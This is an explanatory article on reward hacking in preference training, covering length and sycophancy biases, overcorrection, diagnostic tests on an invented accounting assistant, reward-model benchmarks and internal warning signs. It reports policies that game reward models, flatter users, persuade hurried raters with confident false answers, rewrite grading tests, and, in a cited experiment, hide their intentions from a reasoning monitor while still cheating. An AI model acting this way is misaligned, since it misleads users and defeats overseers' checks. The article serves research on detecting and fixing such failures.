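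Most of the differences in win rate are small, and the adjustment for length is imperfect. The researchers did not measure other features of the chosen answers, so either substitution or overcorrection could explain the losses. Three of the five authors, including Lamparth and Fein, had helped develop the direction-removal method, which did better in most of the comparisons. The researchers did report that method's failure, but they ran the rival method with its original default settings, and tuning might have improved it.

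### What 30 papers measured

Of the 30 papers on reducing reward-model or preference-training biases that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none reported enough to establish a success without side effects:

| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the paper did not check enough other features | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the effect on quality | 13 |

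Two of the five papers in the first row reported favourable results and are there only because of the re-test. None of the 30 papers measured whether a policy had become more confident, which was the side effect seen in the training experiment.

The survey shows that substitution could have gone unnoticed, but not that it happened. Where researchers isolated the effect on quality, the corrections improved it more often than not, and a developer may reasonably accept a small side effect for better answers. One of the few papers to measure refusals found that the corrected reward model chose refusals to harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often.

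### When a length correction goes too far

Overcorrecting for one bias can cause problems even if the reward model has no other bias. Longer answers can contain more useful information, so a reward model that ignores length entirely may become worse at recognising good answers.

One way to correct length bias is to balance the preference data so that chosen answers are not longer overall than rejected ones. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Bu and colleagues (2025) used the same method and dataset and found a smaller drop in accuracy, 3.2 points. They then trained a policy against the balanced reward model, and its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. A GPT-4o judge preferred these answers in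 25% of comparisons with an ordinary policy's answers, and preferred the ordinary policy's in 45%.

Length penalties in DPO can have similar drawbacks. Park and colleagues (2024) added one when training a model to summarise Reddit posts, and at β = 0.05 the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. They did not consider the fall statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was, though each setting had only one training run.

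Developers may also have overcorrected some widely used reward models. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models prefer short answers, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to how developers balanced length in the training data.

To find out whether a correction is too strong, a developer can train policies with only a fraction of it, such as a quarter or a half. If one of these policies beats the policy trained on the original reward, a weaker correction solves the problem. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information at any strength. In the GRPO experiment, neither penalty improved TriviaQA accuracy, but λ = 4 was the smallest value the researchers tried.

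Bu and colleagues' method lets the value of length depend on the prompt, so a long answer to a request for a detailed explanation can still score well. The resulting policy won 37% of its comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens instead of 261. This was a single run, but it suggests that developers can reduce length bias without treating all length as spurious.

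### How length and sycophancy are linked

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Beigi, Jin and colleagues, looks for links between biases inside the reward model. The method trains two networks against each other. A "Hacker" policy searches for high-scoring answers, and an "Auditor" learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal representation of each answer.

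Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the Auditor can't treat them all as exploits. The method flags an answer as suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred answer in the data but differs from it in a direction that does not match the typical difference between chosen and rejected answers.

Beigi and colleagues found that exploits based on length and on sycophancy occupied nearly the same region of the reward model's representations. A detector trained on one kind also worked on the other, and a policy trained to exploit only one showed more of both. Treating the two biases as independent is therefore risky, but the results do not necessarily suggest that a policy would substitute one for the other if one were removed. If the same internal features produce both, correcting those features could reduce both.

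Sycophantic answers can also be shorter than other answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts from Cheng and colleagues' study, all by people the community had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. The exploits in Beigi and colleagues' experiment were long, so penalising length might reduce sycophancy there but slightly encourage it in answers to posts like these. When Lamparth and colleagues instead classified answers by the model's separate verdict on whether the poster was at fault, they found no reliable link with length.

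### Correcting several biases at once

Correcting the reward for several features together leaves the policy fewer ways to switch from exploiting one to exploiting another. If the corrections are linear and developers fit them to the same original reward, correcting for length and then sycophancy gives the same result as correcting for both at once. With other methods, the order can matter. But a joint correction can remove useful information that the features share, such as the extra length of an answer that explains why the user is wrong.

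Success on a fixed dataset is inconclusive whether a method removes one bias or several. A method by Ye and colleagues (2025) brought the correlations between reward and three shortcuts close to zero, but their experiments did not isolate the effect on the quality of trained policies. The evidence for HARVE, which removes the directions for several faults at once, has the same gap.

RRM, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, avoids listing the features in advance. It adds training pairs in which one answer comes from a different prompt and is therefore labeled the loser. Length and formatting don't help identify the winner in these pairs, so the reward model has to rely on whether an answer fits the prompt. A policy trained with DPO on this model's rankings reached a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% using the ordinary reward model, and its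 answers were shorter. However, the reward model's own score on reasoning tasks fell from 94.6 to 90.6. The method should also be less effective against sycophancy than against length or formatting bias, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tracked length but no other spurious feature in the trained policy. Also tracking confidence and sycophancy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, would still leave many features unchecked. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the Skywork reward model from the GRPO experiment and found ten attributes that it rewarded but a stronger language model rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials.

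## How can a developer tell these failures apart?

Most of these failures look alike from the outside: the training objective improves while the answers get worse. They still need different remedies, so this table gives a test and a remedy for each one:

| Failure | Where the error lies | What still looks normal | Test that identifies it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated unfamiliar answers | The reward model's extrapolation | Proxy reward, accuracy on held-out pairs | Independent scores at each checkpoint, then a search of the data for similar answers | Earlier stopping, labels on the policy's new answers |
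| Decline under DPO | A loss that leaves unseen answers free | Training loss | Independent scores, then a search of the policy's answers for kinds that nobody compared | Earlier stopping, training on fresh answers |
| Likelihood displacement | The loss, and similarity between paired answers | Training loss, gap between chosen and rejected answers | Log-probabilities of chosen answers, then samples to see what replaced them | Removing near-identical pairs, a supervised term |
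| Type I reward hacking | A lucky label on a rare answer | Average accuracy | More labels, which reverse the verdict | Relabelling, pessimism |
| Type II reward hacking | An unlucky label on a rare answer | The answers that the policy still gives | Comparison with the reference model's answers, then more labels | Relabelling, staying close to the reference model on rare answers |
| Sycophancy | A preference that labellers share | User ratings | The same question with and without the user's mistaken opinion | Labels from people who check the facts |
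| Confidence or formatting bias | A preference that labellers share | Ranking accuracy, approval | Pairs that differ in one feature | Balanced pairs, a corrected reward |
| Persuasion | Evaluators' lack of time or information | Approval, new labels from the same evaluators | Hurried against well-resourced evaluators | More time, tools and facts for evaluators |
| Bias substitution | A correction that ignores related features | The corrected feature | Policies trained with and without the correction | A weaker or joint correction |

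Type II reward hacking is the easiest to miss, because the only sign of it is an answer that the policy no longer gives.

### An invented case

Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer questions about its accounting software. It collects 40,000 preference pairs from paid raters, runs DPO on them, and then uses reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the same pairs. The proxy reward rises throughout reinforcement learning, but complaints double after launch. Customers say the assistant sends them to menus that don't exist and sometimes tells them to delete their settings folder. This fictional case shows what each test can settle.

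### Comparing the reward with an independent measure

The developer first needs to know whether training made the assistant worse, and when. They take four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage, have each one answer the same 500 questions, and ask support staff to try every answer in the software:

| Checkpoint | KL divergence from the first (nats) | Proxy reward | Answers that work |
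|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 68% |
| 3 | 12 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 4 | 25 | 1.8 | 57% |

With 500 questions, the difference between 68% and 65% could easily be chance, but the fall to 57% is too large for that. The developer can go back to checkpoint 2 while looking for the cause. If the last column had kept rising, the complaints would need another explanation, such as customers asking harder questions than those in the test.

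KL divergence alone would not have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that it doesn't distinguish good changes in the policy from bad ones. A harmful change can also add very little KL divergence. Suppose 5% of questions contain a customer's mistaken belief, and training doubles how often the assistant agrees with it, from 20% to 40%. If nothing else changes, the average KL divergence is only about 0.005 nats.

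The measure must also be independent of the preference labels. A second reward model trained on the same 40,000 pairs would probably miss any bias in them.

Some of the bad answers may have been just as bad before training. Yao and colleagues look for failures that training created. They take the prompts where the trained model earns a higher proxy reward than the original model, and measure how often its answers to those prompts show reward hacking. If this rate is higher than the rate over all prompts, the reward gains went disproportionately to bad answers. They found this in several of their experiments with image questions and automated rewards.

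However, the measure does not show whether the original answer was good. Counting the changes is more direct. In the invented case, the assistant had corrected 45 earlier mistakes by checkpoint 4, but it also got 70 questions wrong that it had got right at checkpoint 1, and those 70 answers are the ones to examine.

This test cannot identify the cause. Overrated unfamiliar answers, biased labels and persuasive errors can all produce the same curve.

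### Tracking the probabilities of answers

The DPO stage could have done damage too, so the developer compares the log-probabilities of held-out answers before and after it. On average, the chosen answers fell by 12 nats and the rejected answers by 30. Some fall is normal, so the developer samples new answers to see what has gained probability. Most are rewordings of the chosen answers and work just as often, which suggests that the displacement was harmless. If refusals or wrong instructions had gained probability instead, the CHES score could help find the pairs responsible.

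The developer also samples answers from the reference model. On questions about lost data, the reference model suggests restoring a backup 12% of the time, but the trained policy does so only 1% of the time. The developer can't tell from log-probabilities whether this advice should have become rarer, so someone has to judge it again.

### Relabelling the suspect answers

There are now three suspects. The developer finds pairs that contain each kind of answer and collects 25 new labels on a typical pair:

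| Kind of answer | Comparisons in the data | Original result | New labels in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the settings folder | 1 | Won | 6 of 25 |
| Restore a backup | 1 | Lost | 20 of 25 |
| Confidently name a menu that doesn't exist | About 900 | Usually won | 19 of 25 |

The first two results reverse the original label, so labeling errors due to chance had promoted bad advice and suppressed good advice. The third result confirms the original label. If raters had no preference for the confident answer, the probability that at least 19 of 25 would choose it is less than 1%. More labels from these raters would not help.

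Each new label should come from a different member of the original pool, because 25 labels from one person mostly measure that person's consistency. The developer should also leave the original label out of the count. A lucky answer comes under suspicion partly because it won, so counting that win would bias the result in its favour.

Relabelling can show that raters share a preference, but not that the preference is mistaken. In this case the support staff can tell that it is, because they know which menus exist. An even split may mean that every rater is guessing, or that half of them firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Asking the same people again would show which is true.

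If the data contains nothing like the suspect answer, there is no label to correct. If raters reject that answer but the reward model scores it highly, the reward model has probably extrapolated badly.

Some evidence suggests that correcting labels improves the final policy. In *CleanRM* (2026), researchers trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and used them to train two policies. Every method that corrected for noisy labels produced safer policies than ordinary training. With Qwen3-8B, for example, two earlier methods raised the safety score on HarmBench from 0.665 to 0.705 and 0.727, and CleanRM scored higher still. A developer can't tell from these scores how many of the wrong labels came from chance and how many from a shared bias.

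### Scoring pairs that differ in one feature

The confident answers may have won because of their wording, their formatting or the precise-looking menu names. The developer can find out by changing one of these at a time and scoring both versions. For wording, Fein and colleagues give the order that rewards should follow when the reward model is capable of judging the question:

plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong

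Suppose the company's reward model scores these four answers 2.1, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.7. The plain wrong answer should rank last, but the model's confidence bias puts it second, ahead of the hedged correct one.

Style can also outweigh correctness in a reward model's score. In an example about Schrödinger's cat from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model scored a correct answer at 4.48 and a version with one wrong word at 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

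Their benchmark has three versions of every correct and incorrect answer: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing all the combinations reveals the direction of a bias. These are the accuracies of two of the models they tested:

| Which answer has the more elaborate style | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| Neither | 74.7% | 67.6% |
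| The wrong one | 46.6% | 69.4% |

The first model favours elaborate answers, while the second, a DPO-trained model's implicit reward, seems to slightly favour plainer ones. Their overall averages, 70.1% and 64.8%, don't show this difference.

This kind of test covers only the features that someone thought to vary. An edit can also change more than the developer intended, as when removing the formatting makes instructions harder to follow. The developer also has to look for the feature in the policy's own answers. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes evaluator stress tests that combine the two steps by altering the policy's answers during training and flagging checkpoints where the score responds mainly to format.

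### Comparing hurried and well-resourced evaluators

The assistant might also have become better at making false answers convincing. To check, the developer takes 120 questions that it got wrong at both checkpoint 2 and checkpoint 4. One group of raters gets two minutes per answer and no access to the software, while support staff get the software and as long as they need:

| Evaluators | Wrong answers accepted, checkpoint 2 | Wrong answers accepted, checkpoint 4 |
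|---|---|---|
| Hurried, all answers | 35% | 55% |
| Hurried, confident answers only | 58% | 60% |
| Well-resourced, all answers | 6% | 8% |

Hurried raters accept confident wrong answers at almost the same rate as before, so the overall rise in acceptance comes mostly from confident answers becoming more common. A fixed preference for confidence explains this result, even though the first row alone would suggest that the assistant had learned to persuade. Persuasion would be the better explanation if acceptance had also risen sharply among equally confident answers.

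The two groups differ in time, tools and expertise, so a developer can't tell from the comparison which of these matters most. The comparison also works only if someone can find the right answer, because both groups may accept the same false answer to a question that even experts can't settle.

The developer can now relabel the two rare kinds of advice, have raters check menu names in the software, and train again. The developer then needs to repeat the first test, since discouraging false confidence could make the assistant hedge every answer.

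### Do reward model benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Spotting a bad reward model before training a policy on it would save compute. Benchmarks such as RewardBench are meant to help with this by measuring how often a reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one. Their scores predict how well a reward model will work for best-of-N sampling, but they predict reinforcement learning results much less reliably.

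Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with each of four reward models. The policy averaged 56.8 on their tests before this training:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback data | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback data | 73.6 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 61.8 |

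A gap of almost 19 points between reward models on the benchmark made hardly any difference to the policies' average scores. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy, but the four policies are within 1.2 points of each other, so their exact order may mean little.

RM-Bench appeared to predict the performance of PPO-trained policies better than RewardBench did. Across four reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51). Liu and colleagues also used a different accuracy measure for coding than for mathematics and safety because code usually comes in one style. Such choices make results from a small sample harder to trust.

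A much larger test came from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*. For 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling with 16 answers. The researchers also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a Tülu 3 policy that scored 54.1:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tülu models, with training prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
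| 3 deliberately bad ones, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 3 built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tülu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

The correlation is 0.72 over all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad reward models. A developer could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment, depending on whether it includes reward models that nobody would use. The correlation turns negative because the three highest scorers came from a different line of models than the policy. Those three also led on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench.

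Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of using that reward model directly. The amount of optimisation may matter too. Best-of-N with 16 samples moves at most about 1.8 nats from the starting policy, while PPO can go much further.

Other studies agree that accuracy is a weak guide. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than the benchmark score. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making the policy's answers longer, whereas answer lengths stayed much more stable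 with a 72-billion-parameter one.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that the link is weak partly because some ranking errors do no harm and some even help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best. Training on these correct rewards first moves the policy to the mediocre answer, where it can stall for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one, yet a benchmark would count that reward as a mistake.

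They therefore propose a more forgiving measure. It ignores a ranking error if the worse answer still scores below the average of the policy's own answers, because training usually makes such an answer less likely. They tested this with 13 reward models and four language models, using another reward model in place of the true reward. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

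Accuracy also doesn't measure why a reward model picked an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their verdicts in words, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, though the reward rose in both cases.

The difference showed up in the models' explanations. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B gave a wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, RRM-32B might prefer a sympathetic answer because it contained a bulleted list. Label accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that also requires the right reason correlated at 0.947 on HelpSteer3.

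That figure may partly measure how closely a model's explanations resemble Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini prepared the reference explanations, judged whether other explanations matched them, and had by far the lowest rate of wrong reasons itself. The method also works only for reward models that write explanations, and a written explanation may not be the actual reason for the verdict.

For now, a very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score alone is not enough reason to choose one. A developer can learn more from a short training run with independent scoring.

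### Warning signs inside the models

Some researchers look for reward hacking in a model's internal activity. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes two measures from Miao and colleagues. The first comes with InfoRM, a reward model that learns to compress each answer into a representation containing mainly the information that predicts preferences. Over-optimised answers tend to fall outside the usual clusters of these representations, and the Cluster Separation Index measures how far outside they are.

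The second measure, energy loss, uses the sum of the absolute values in the hidden states of the policy's final layer. During reward hacking, this sum drops sharply compared with the original model. Miao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the answer depends less on the prompt. Tracking it takes little extra compute because the model already calculates these values.

If that interpretation is right, energy loss should work best for detecting stock refusals and other templates that ignore the question. It should be less useful for detecting sycophancy, since a sycophantic answer depends closely on what the user said. A cluster measure may miss a bias that was common in the preference data, because the resulting answers would not look unusual.

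The survey gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either measure. When hacking is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. For example, if 1% of answers are hacked, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of normal answers, only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

Some of this evidence is preliminary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports clear differences between a policy's hidden states for eight over-optimised answers and eight normal ones, in a project where one reward model had learned to favour apologies. With a sample this small, a monitor that raised no false alarms on eight normal answers could still raise them on about 30% of normal answers overall.

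It is safer for developers to use a warning sign to decide which answers people should inspect than to train the model against it. Wang and colleagues warn that once a measure becomes part of the training objective, the policy can learn to satisfy it while the underlying fault remains. They cite an experiment in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

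### Three ways to classify the failures

Developers can classify these failures by statistical cause: scarce data, biased labels or an underspecified loss. Wang and colleagues instead classify them by where the exploitation occurs. A policy may exploit surface features such as length, shortcuts such as invented reasoning, the evaluator's blind spots, or the surrounding environment, for example by rewriting the tests that grade its code.

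A third classification uses the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. In the regressional variant, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In the extremal variant, the proxy stops tracking the target at unusual values. In the causal variant, optimization changes something that accompanies quality but does not produce it. In the adversarial variant, an agent manipulates the measure.

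The three classifications line up only partly:

| Failure | Statistical cause | Place of exploitation | Closest Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated unfamiliar answers | No data | Evaluator | Extremal |
| Likelihood displacement | Permissive loss | None | None |
| Type I and Type II | Chance and scarce data | None | Regressional |
| Sycophancy, confidence, formatting | Biased labels | Surface features | Causal |
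| Persuasion | Labels that worsen as the policy changes | Evaluator or shortcuts | Causal or adversarial |

The statistical classification is the most useful for choosing a remedy, because a developer can use it to decide whether to collect more labels, collect better ones or change the loss. Classifying failures by where the exploitation happens is more useful for deciding what to monitor, but displacement and unlucky labels don't fit naturally into any of its categories because the policy isn't exploiting anything in those cases.

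The Goodhart variants are useful for forming hypotheses. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call them "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a symptom such as reward rising while quality falls fits several variants. To call a failure adversarial, for instance, a developer would need evidence that the model was targeting its evaluator.

### Why the rates should not be pooled

A single reward hacking rate that combines all these test results could be misleading, because the tests may not measure the same thing. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety, and they declined to calculate a pooled effect across incompatible outcomes. They also avoided comparing numbers from different papers when differences in method changed what the numbers measured.

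An average of the percentages reported for these preference-training failures would not describe any model, because each percentage measures something different. A judge classed 43% of one model's answers to image questions as reward hacking, under one deliberately weak reward. The 34% average for inappropriate agreement is a share of messages that researchers wrote to invite it. The 9.9% chance of a single lucky label applies to hypothetical datasets with three answers.

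Pooling results can mislead even when one developer runs all the tests on one model. Suppose the accounting assistant agrees with the customer in 20 of 50 questions that contain a mistaken belief, and invents a menu in 19 of 950 ordinary questions. Counting every question equally gives a failure rate of 3.9%, while averaging the two rates gives 21%. The developer could lower the first figure by adding more ordinary questions, without fixing either fault.
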